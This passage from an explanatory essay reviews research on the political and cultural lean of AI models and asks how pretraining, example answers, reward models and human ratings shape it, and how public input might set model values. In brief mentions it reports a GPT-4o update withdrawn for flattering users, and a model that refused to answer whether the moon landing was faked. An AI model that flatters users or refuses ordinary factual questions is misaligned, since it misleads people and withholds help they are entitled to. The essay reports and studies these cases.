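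GPT-3.5's answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers of this kind to 23 of the 62 statements. Across ten prompts with the same meaning, its overall position moved by more than the distance the quiz's website puts between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

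Yet it never left the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, and neither did Mistral 7B, the other model in that experiment. Random results would have fallen outside that quarter at least once. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing earlier work in which models' political lean kept the same direction across different questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with different prompts and option orders, and their main results held. The criticism does rule out treating a model's exact coordinates as a fact about it.

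Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that many tests also mistake a refusal to engage for partisan bias, and they use a statistical method from educational testing to separate the two. If a model declines to praise either party's policies, a test that forces it to answer may record a preference that users never see.

Khan and colleagues offer the broadest criticism, which is aimed at claims about culture. They gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model answered in words or with a number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher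 could therefore find that a model resembles Germany with the options in one order and another country with the order reversed.

They also found that a model's agreement with a country on some values did little to predict its agreement on others. And they revisited an experiment in which researchers made a model choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The experiment's main findings did not hold up once the model could say that it was indifferent, so forcing a choice can create a preference where there was none.

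This is strong evidence against fine distinctions between countries, but weaker evidence against the American lean, which also appears when models are not forced to choose. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) removed the subject from real chatbot requests to make 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues, also from real chats. Ten models responded to a large sample of these prompts, and another model classified each response as for, against or neutral on the issue.

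On 20 issues for which the researchers compared the models with American voters, all ten models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models also resembled one another on the vast majority of issues. In an earlier version of the study, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 of them and clearly for or against on 111. Some of those 111 are subjects such as domestic violence, where almost everyone would want a model to take a side, but people disagree on most of the 212 issues.

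The political lean shows up in poll answers, in essays and in the judgments of both Democrats and Republicans, so it is unlikely to be an accident of wording. Its size is harder to establish because it depends heavily on the questions asked and on what counts as balance.

### A technologist's outlook or an educated liberal's?

So far the evidence fits a general educated liberal outlook better than a specifically Bay Area one. The tuned OpenAI models tested in OpinionQA were closest in opinion to liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans, a group that includes many professors and lawyers as well as software founders. The overall scores are little help in determining whether the models are closer to founders or to other liberals on the subjects where the two disagree.

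GPT-5.5's economic answers are hard to attribute to any one group. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Most of the technology founders surveyed in 2017 held similar views on both issues, and on the death penalty, so a founder, a Democratic donor or a sociology lecturer would probably give the same answers.

The Political Compass Test has a separate economic scale, but that scale combines answers about redistribution, markets and business. Someone who wanted high taxes and light regulation, as many founders did, would therefore score near the centre, as would someone with moderate views on everything. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that tests with a single axis are insufficient. They found that closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, were markedly more culturally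 progressive than open ones. Many closed models come from companies in or near San Francisco, so Bay Area influence could explain this gap, but so could differences in the amount or kind of post-training.

Questions about unions, firing and surge pricing would be much better tests of whether an assistant expresses technology founders' opinions. Support for rules on guns or pollution would not settle this, since founders tended to favour such rules too. A total for left-leaning answers can't reveal an assistant whose answers favour both single-payer health care and weaker unions. The IssueBench templates could reveal that combination if someone used them to request a few thousand essays, poems and speeches about collective bargaining and Uber's fares.

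The results on religion conflict. OpenAI's tuned models matched frequent churchgoers poorly across OpinionQA as a whole, but Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on the topic of religion. The GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested also varied on religion, but nearly all of the answers that 21 models gave to Zhang and colleagues' everyday prompts were secular.

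A difference in the task may explain this. A model can agree in a poll that religion is good for society and then advise the parent of the sixteen-year-old without mentioning God, prayer or the family's priest. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) is a benchmark for such omissions in everyday ethical advice. These omissions are probably closer than poll answers to what Vance meant by "extremely secular". But leaving religion out would also be normal in most European newspapers, so it wouldn't be evidence of specifically Californian values.

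The strongest evidence against a specifically Bay Area outlook is how alike the models are, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. IssueBench included Alibaba's Qwen models, and in the *Post*'s test DeepSeek's model gave left-leaning answers nearly as often as OpenAI's. Bay Area views could still have some influence, because developers elsewhere may train on text that American assistants wrote, which The Decoder suggests as one reason for Grok's lean. But the beliefs of a particular company's staff are a poor explanation for a lean that so many companies' models share.

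*Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports the view of Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, that companies' decisions can introduce biases that extend beyond partisan politics. Left–right tests tend to obscure such biases. Attitudes to technology are a likely example. Fourteen of the issues in IssueBench concern digital technology, including cryptocurrency regulation and military drones, and an assistant could share its makers' enthusiasm for technology on these issues without sounding like either party.

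An assistant could also disagree with its makers about the dangers of AI. Santurkar and colleagues mention that Anthropic's early models claimed that AI is not an existential threat to humanity, although many people in the communities from which Anthropic drew its staff think it might be. This is only one answer from models of 2022, but it concerns the subject that probably mattered most to the people who built them.

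## How much of the lean comes from human feedback?

Researchers could test whether raters cause an assistant's lean by training one base model on ratings from different groups of people and checking whether the resulting assistants lean differently. They could also train different base models on the same ratings and check whether the assistants end up with similar views. Most of the published evidence instead compares a base model with a finished assistant. By then the developer has added example answers and written rules as well as ratings, so the comparison can't show how much of the lean came from the ratings.

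The formula for RLHF suggests how to divide up the responsibility on a single question. Training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving an answer, so on a logarithmic scale the contributions simply add:

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Suppose a base model tells the parent of the sixteen-year-old to let her decide about church (answer A) 60% of the time, rising to 70% after training on example answers and 95% in the finished assistant. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.94, so the pretraining text contributed 0.41, the example answers 0.44 and the reward 2.10, or about 71% of the total. A developer that kept a copy of the model at each stage could do this calculation for real questions. But it couldn't attribute all 2.10 to its raters, because written rules may supply part of the reward and the reward model has biases that don't come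 from the raters.

### The same ratings on different base models

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to produce a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original model's values remain after that training. They examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

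The researchers asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score possible one-word answers. In earlier work, they had two reward models each score every item in their vocabularies this way. The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

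Christian and colleagues asked the ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers with a psychologists' word list for agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was moderate, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers on average. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

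A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the same models also ranked the authority, loyalty and sanctity words higher as answers to what the worst thing in the world is. A model that scores "tradition" highly as both the best and the worst thing may just be favouring the word regardless of the question.

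The split between agency and communion also appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama base models gave to the words, before any post-training. To see how large it was, the researchers ran the RLHF formula backwards. If one treats Llama as a tuned version of Gemma, the reward that would have produced it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, apart from a constant. That ratio can be enormous for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

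score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. A word that falls from 60% to 10% scores about −0.63, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero. In a comparison of two small models that Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions, "Freedom" had the highest score of some 85,500 vocabulary items and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with size.

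In the experiment that bears most directly on raters, Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Runs on a different dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, suggested that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned further towards communion than the Gemma one, and its gap with Llama remained even at 106,000 comparisons.

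A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves each original model's ability to write text, and this may also have preserved its leanings. So the remaining gap doesn't clearly show that a huge number of ordinary comparisons would fail to close it.

Faced with the parent's question, someone who prizes agency might let the girl decide, while someone who prizes communion might worry about a family that no longer worships together. The experiment doesn't show whether assistants' advice would differ in this way, because it tested one-word answers and the researchers did not train assistants on these reward models. Their own runs used models of only two or three billion parameters and began from versions that Meta and Google had already tuned, so the gap at the start reflected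 some of those companies' choices as well as the pretraining text. Even with these limits, the experiment shows that two developers could buy identical ratings and end up with reward models that favour different values.

### Different ratings on the same base model

Ali and colleagues came closest to running the opposite experiment with real people. They tuned separate models on ratings from men and women, or from liberals and conservatives, and the models differed slightly in toxicity and emotional awareness. They didn't measure the models' political opinions.

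In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did measure opinions, and they separated the effect of example answers from that of ratings. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saving copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions drawn from PRISM, such as whether to stop immigration, covering 11 topics. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

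The example answers had a large, early effect. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on WildChat made it 38 points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of the training. The Alpaca dataset contains instructions and answers written by a language model, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca instead made it 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. People had assembled both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

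Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on ratings, using two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's 2022 data, and three algorithms. They describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong. With one algorithm, SimPO, UltraFeedback raised support on immigration by 18 points, more than Alpaca's example answers had, and on climate change by 27. Still, most of the changes were smaller, and the stances that the example answers had set usually remained.

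The researchers suspected that the comparisons contained little political contrast. When they checked, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in things like length and tone, which agrees with Obi and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's data. The researchers then built a dataset with as much contrast as possible. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer always won, and in the other it always lost, as if two groups of raters had disagreed about every prompt.

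The effect depended on the algorithm. With PPO, the reinforcement learning method most associated with RLHF, the small Llama model's support for immigration barely moved, whether the supporting or the opposing answer always won. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and reducing the penalty's weight, β, allowed larger changes. Direct preference optimisation raised support by 53 points when the supporting answer always won. When the opposing answer always won, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because training on the example answers had left that stance with a low probability.

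Ratings can therefore change a model's politics, but only if raters choose between answers that differ politically and the algorithm allows the model to change. Public datasets seldom include such choices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current ratings might, but the companies don't release them.

### What reward models score highly

Another approach is to examine the reward model itself, which is nearer to the ratings than a finished assistant is. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models and 493 of the poll questions in OpinionQA. Instead of asking a model to choose an option, Elle paired each option with the question and recorded its score. The scores then became percentages:

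share of option i = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ))

If four options score 1, 0, 0 and −1, their shares are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Elle compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues.

Testing a reward model directly avoids a problem with testing finished assistants, which may refuse to answer or change their answer with the wording. A reward model always returns a score. That score measures which answers training would encourage, but the assistant's eventual answers also depend on the starting model, the KL penalty and any other rewards.

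The reward models best matched people from the American South and those with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than some religious groups and people at the political extremes. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference data encode the views of coastal liberals, who are presumably well educated and live outside the South.

A reward model could also appear to represent some groups better than others without favouring anybody's opinions. If it had learned nothing about politics and scored both options of every question equally, its shares would be 50% and 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 would match it with a score of 0.95, and a group that splits 75 to 25 with a score of only 0.75. The reward model would therefore appear to represent whichever group was most divided or answered most carelessly. Elle's seven models broadly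 agreed, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because several reward models with weak preferences would also rank the groups similarly. The seven also agreed only moderately on region and education, which the headline result depends on. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for levels of education, compared with 0.91 for income groups.

Elle used one question format and models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the feedback for Starling, one of the seven models, so Starling's scores are partly evidence about GPT-4.

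Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used a different test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and got a different answer. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on standard preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest, UltraRM, had the strongest left lean and was also one of Elle's seven models.

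The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Elle measured how closely the distribution of scores resembles the distribution of poll answers, while Fulay and colleagues measured which of two statements scores higher. A poorly paid worker in Alabama may well agree with left-leaning statements about wages and unions. Fulay and colleagues measured lean more directly, although GPT-3.5 may have made the left-leaning statements more persuasive.

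They then trained reward models without rater preferences, starting from the Pythia base models, whose pretraining data is public. These reward models learned only to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four datasets of science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the left-leaning political statements still scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

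Political content in the training data is an unlikely cause, because the researchers found very little and removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a quirk of style, such as more uses of "not". A simple model that only counts short runs of words showed a similar lean on the dataset of everyday facts, so style may explain the lean there, but the model didn't show a similar lean on the other three datasets. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, but Christian and colleagues' work suggests that the Pythia models had already learned from their pretraining text to associate left-leaning statements with true or reputable ones. Nobody had rated these models' answers for helpfulness, kindness or politics, so a lean to the left doesn't require human feedback.

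Both kinds of reward model gave higher scores to left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, and to right-leaning ones on taxes. On taxes and unions, this is close to the reverse of the views of the technology founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed in 2017, most of whom wanted higher taxes on the rich and weaker unions. The comparison is rough because the statements about taxes may not have concerned the rich. But unions are one of the few subjects on which founders differ from other liberals, and there the reward models' scores matched the other liberals' views.

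### When the reward doesn't reach the assistant

A reward model's leanings may also fail to reach the assistant trained on it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag. They filled in the names of 181 countries and had Starling's reward model score the answers. For the countries in a Gallup poll of Americans from 2017, its ranking correlated with the public's at 0.93. It placed Britain, Canada and Japan near the top and North Korea last. (Its favourite among all 181 was Morocco, which is hard to explain as American prejudice.)

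The assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries differently. Its opinions of countries closely resembled those of other models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, and models built on Llama 2 also resembled one another. Ryan and colleagues conclude that if questions of this kind don't come up in training, the reward can't change the answers, and the assistant keeps the base model's preferences. If a developer's prompts are mostly about spreadsheets and recipes, the reward model could therefore strongly favor certain answers about religion without training the assistant to give them.

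### Before and after post-training

Comparisons of base models with finished assistants cover more models and more subjects, but they can't show that raters cause the lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most scored left of centre on nearly all the quizzes. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, which would suggest that post-training creates the lean.

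But the base models also scored about the same as a program choosing answers at random. About 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models, and the software that sorted the rest matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. A model that answers incoherently will score near the centre even if it has absorbed a political lean from its training text. Rozado calls the comparison inconclusive and says the lean could come from pretraining and become visible only once a model can answer questions.

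His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), supports that possibility. The quizzes again put base models near the centre, but his other three methods found a very mild lean to the left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of open models and found that every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning material, and that the pretraining data contained more political content than the post-training data. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, for most models even before post-training. A correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the stances, but these results make it hard to maintain that base models start out neutral. The main evidence on the other side is that OpinionQA's older base models were closest to moderates and people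 on low incomes.

On international questions the change during post-training is clearer. Ryan and colleagues compared base and tuned models on 245 poll questions answered by people in seven countries. Llama 2's base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The Americans' lead over Jordanians grew from 0.3 points to 4.5, and their lead over the Chinese from 1.4 to 3.1, while their position relative to Germans and Australians did not change significantly. Llama 2's preference data came from people, but the other three chat models, whose preference data came from GPT-4, moved in similar ways. So the shift towards American opinion doesn't depend on human raters, unless one counts those who helped train GPT-4.

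Training on example answers again seems to have produced much of the lean, at least on a related test. Ryan and colleagues had models guess the secret word in a party game from transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players. Base models did about equally badly on all three groups. Training on one set of example answers raised accuracy by 36 points for the Americans, 28 for the Nigerians and 20 for the Indians. Later training on preferences had a much smaller effect.

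Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether post-training moves a model towards its maker's country. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a model that always picked the first country, say, would not look biased. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The four Chinese companies' models scored as follows:

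| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from taking China's side about 46% of the time to about 95%. It also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to one called Bretherland. Post-training moved all three Western models, from Meta, Google and France's Mistral, away from China. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, but a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

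The paper's title attributes the lean to "the humans", but the experiment identifies only a stage of training. Bladon and Bent say they can't separate the effects of example answers, human feedback and safety training. They also can't tell whether a company intended the change or caused it while pursuing something else, such as politeness. They acknowledge that base models may hold preferences that their test fails to bring out. Still, Qwen's base model answered the questions readily and showed no significant preference, so Alibaba's post-training must have either created the preference or made it visible. At the level of countries, the result supports the idea that assistants acquire some of their makers' outlook, but it can't show whether an American company's assistant is closer to the views of San Francisco than to those of Ohio.

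### Comparing the causes

Pretraining text best explains why so many companies' models lean the same way. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have different staff, rules and raters, but their models are trained on overlapping public text. It also accounts for the lean of Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models, whose training used no rater feedback. But pretraining text can't easily explain differences between companies. In the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5's answers argued only the left-leaning side far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did, and OpenAI's and Google's pretraining text seems unlikely to differ by nearly that much.

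Something in post-training must be responsible for most of that gap, and written rules are a strong candidate. An instruction to be neutral reduced the slant in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment. But Google's and OpenAI's rules both call for neutrality, so the text of the rules can't be the whole explanation. The companies may enforce them differently or use different example answers. None of the experiments described here changed a developer's written rules while keeping its example answers and ratings the same.

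Example answers have the strongest experimental support of any part of post-training as a source of the lean, and they offer a second explanation for why models resemble each other. Much of the material that open developers use came from OpenAI's models, including the WildChat conversations, so whatever OpenAI's staff and raters taught GPT-3.5 may have spread to other developers' models. Rozado raises this possibility but doubts that every model he tested had learned from enough of ChatGPT's text to determine its politics. However, a fairly small amount of text can change a model's politics. He made GPT-3.5 lean right with about 32,000 passages, some from conservative magazines and books and others written by GPT-3.5 itself, and made it lean left with a similar number.

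Safety training could produce an unintended lean. A model taught never to demean immigrants or transgender people may also become reluctant to argue for stricter border controls or against transgender athletes in women's sport. Rozado similarly suggests that a model may extend cultural norms about acceptable speech to political questions. There is little direct evidence. Bhatia and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, many of which concern harmlessness, hardly changed a model's stance on abortion, but that is one old dataset and companies now do much more safety training. They also cite a 2026 post by Engels and others reporting that example answers, rather than later training, drive the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. If so, safety training and example answers are largely the same cause of any lean.

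On some questions, the evidence supports one side's position. An assistant that says human activity is warming the climate will look left-leaning in the United States, and no developer should train it to say otherwise. Accuracy could also explain why reward models score left-leaning statements on climate so highly, but not a preference for abolishing the death penalty or strengthening unions, because people who agree on every fact can disagree about both. Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty, but that doesn't show that executions are just.

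Raters' choices can shift a model's political lean a lot when the answers they choose between differ politically, as the experiment with imaginary raters showed. But such differences are rare in the public data, real groups of raters have produced only small differences between models, and models lean even without human ratings. For open models, human ratings are therefore probably a minor source of the political lean, and hiring different people to rate the same sort of answers would probably not remove it. Ratings may matter more for tone, caution and how often an assistant takes a side.

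Whether this also holds for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is unknown. Their developers don't publish the base models, the example answers, the ratings or the value of β, so outsiders can't compare the assistants with their base models or do the log-odds calculation. Developers of open models often release the base model and the finished one but not the versions in between. Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on OLMo, an open model whose developers do release those versions, to see at which stage its preferences change. To find out how much the raters' identity matters, a developer would instead have to train the same assistant twice, with the same prompts, answers and rules but different raters.

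## How could more people's values count, and should they?

A developer that knew exactly how much its raters' identity mattered would still have to decide whose values its assistant should have. Proposals include matching national public opinion, serving each user's own values, staying neutral on contested questions, and following principles that people of every outlook could accept. These goals conflict even in ordinary cases, such as that of the parent whose sixteen-year-old no longer wants to go to church.

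### Matching the public

Vance's demand that developers answer to the American people suggests the first goal, which has the advantage of being measurable. An assistant that scored near 1 on OpinionQA would closely match the public's poll answers, whatever its makers thought about religion or unions.

It's less clear how to turn a set of opinions that matches the public's into advice. Suppose 60% of Americans think the girl should decide for herself. An assistant could give every parent that answer, but this would leave out the other 40%. Or it could give 60% of parents one answer and 40% the other, which would match the public's split, but each family's advice would depend on chance.

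Majorities can also be badly wrong, and minorities suffer for it. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An assistant that followed majority opinion in 1958 would have advised interracial couples not to marry. Supporters of matching can reply that democracies have the same problem and protect certain rights from majority votes. An assistant could have similar limits, but then somebody would have to choose which rights to protect, and public opinion would no longer be the only standard.

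It also matters which public the assistant matches. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The best case for using them as the reference group is that many leading developers are American, and American voters choose the government that regulates them. These facts support giving Americans a say in the rules, but they do little to justify an assistant that gives a student in Lagos the average American's opinions.

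Counting everyone in the world equally might not please critics of San Francisco or the companies they criticise, because it would probably give assistants more religious values, and more conservative views on sex and the family, than most Americans hold. Pew found in 2019 that 72% of Americans and 7% of Nigerians thought society should accept homosexuality. Matching an assistant to each country's values would give Nigerians one that most of them agreed with, but a gay teenager in Lagos might badly need a different one.

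### Serving the user, or staying neutral

An assistant could instead start from the user's own values. For example, it would help a devout Catholic parent think about a problem as a Catholic. This might serve religious conservatives better than using the national average of people's values, since the average American goes to church less than they do. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes a compromise in which ChatGPT is objective by default and users can adapt it.

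The difficulty with tailoring is that an answer often affects people other than the user. If the girl's mother is devout and her father isn't, each could consult an assistant tailored to their own views and become more certain of being right. The girl, who has the most at stake, isn't the user. Tailoring can also turn into flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Few people would want assistants tailored to each user's values without limits. One of OpenAI's test prompts is written as if by a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. An assistant that served only this user's values would help, so a developer that trains it to refuse is setting a limit based on someone else's values.

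Neutrality seems to avoid much of this, because the assistant would give the parent the main considerations on each side and leave the decision to the family. But someone still has to list the contested questions, as with the developers' existing rules. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI set out to remove political bias without defining the term.

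No simple test produces an acceptable list of contested questions. If a question counts as contested whenever a large part of the public disagrees, an assistant would have to be neutral about evolution, since more than a third of Americans tell Gallup that God created humans in their present form. A test based on disagreement among experts makes it hard to classify questions about church, which have no agreed experts. The list also depends on the country. Americans still argue about the death penalty, while every member of the European Union has abolished it.

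### Principles that everyone could accept

In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers look for principles that "are widely held to be fair" (quoted in Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). In his view, they don't need to find the true moral theory.

Gabriel considered several ways to find principles that people with different values could accept. One is to look for overlap between moral traditions, for instance on basic human rights. Another, which he took from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be a parent or a teenager, devout or secular, would probably not want an assistant that always sided with parents or always with teenagers. They might prefer one that explained each person's concerns to the other.

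The obvious objection is that someone has to judge what people would choose in that position. A devout parent may think that nobody who understood the stakes would risk a child's soul. If a secular philosopher excluded that argument as unreasonable, the philosopher would have much the same power as the staff who write model rules today.

Gabriel proposes choosing values through a fair procedure, so that people can accept the result even when they dislike it. This helps because it is easier to check whether everyone had an equal vote than whether a principle is just. But the procedure's designers still make many choices that affect the outcome, as Anthropic's experiment with public input shows.

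### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, invited Americans to write rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data.

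The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech, even offensive speech. Participants generally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

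Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 and is included. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.665 and is left out, even though 82.5% of all voters would support it if the groups were the same size.

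Huang and colleagues chose this rule to protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority", but it also removes the questions on which people most need a decision. Suppose someone had proposed that the AI should tell parents to respect a teenager's choice about religion, and 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed. The score would be 0.45. The opposite statement would score even lower, so the constitution would contain neither. The model's answer would then depend on its pretraining text and whatever general principles did get in. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they also left conflicts between principles to the model.

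The participants agreed on most statements. On a scale from 0 (everyone voted the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25. That is encouraging, but people who agree that an AI should be respectful may still disagree about what respect requires.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides of a question and helping people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

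### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness. This is close to the controlled experiment that outsiders can't run on commercial assistants, but it varied the rules rather than the raters.

The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test of social bias, with a particularly large improvement on disability. Raters found the models about equally helpful. It is unclear which model did better on harm, because the paper describes the same scores as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another. The gap was small either way, at 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of the time.

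Replacing Anthropic's constitution with the public's did not change which political groups the model resembled most on OpinionQA. If Anthropic's written principles had been the main source of the model's political lean, the replacement should have shifted it. The test isn't decisive, because the two texts overlapped heavily and neither was a party platform, but the result fits other evidence that much of an assistant's political lean comes from elsewhere in training.

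The public's model also matched every political group two to three percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, which human respondents seldom do. It was more likely to answer controversial questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists know it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

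This result is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant's answers to match the public's. A roughly representative group of Americans chose the rules, and those rules made the model's answers less like Americans' answers. The participants wanted a chatbot to be impartial, as people may want a judge to be even when they share the judge's politics. An assistant that does what the public asked can therefore score lower when representativeness is measured with opinion polls.

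The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic's own staff again mainly wrote the 2026 constitution.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

OpenAI had also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 on a pilot, described in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI that concerned them most. A larger OpenAI study, *Collective alignment* (2025), covered about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

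Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. To avoid offering four versions of the same view, the researchers generated three of the answers to express different opinions about how an assistant should respond. The fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants did not read the Model Spec. The researchers then gave it to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, which ranked the same answers in the order the document seemed to require.

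People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI notes that the model doing the ranking had learned from human preference data, so it may have been predicting what people like as well as applying the rules. The researchers also chose the prompts, which may have affected the figure.

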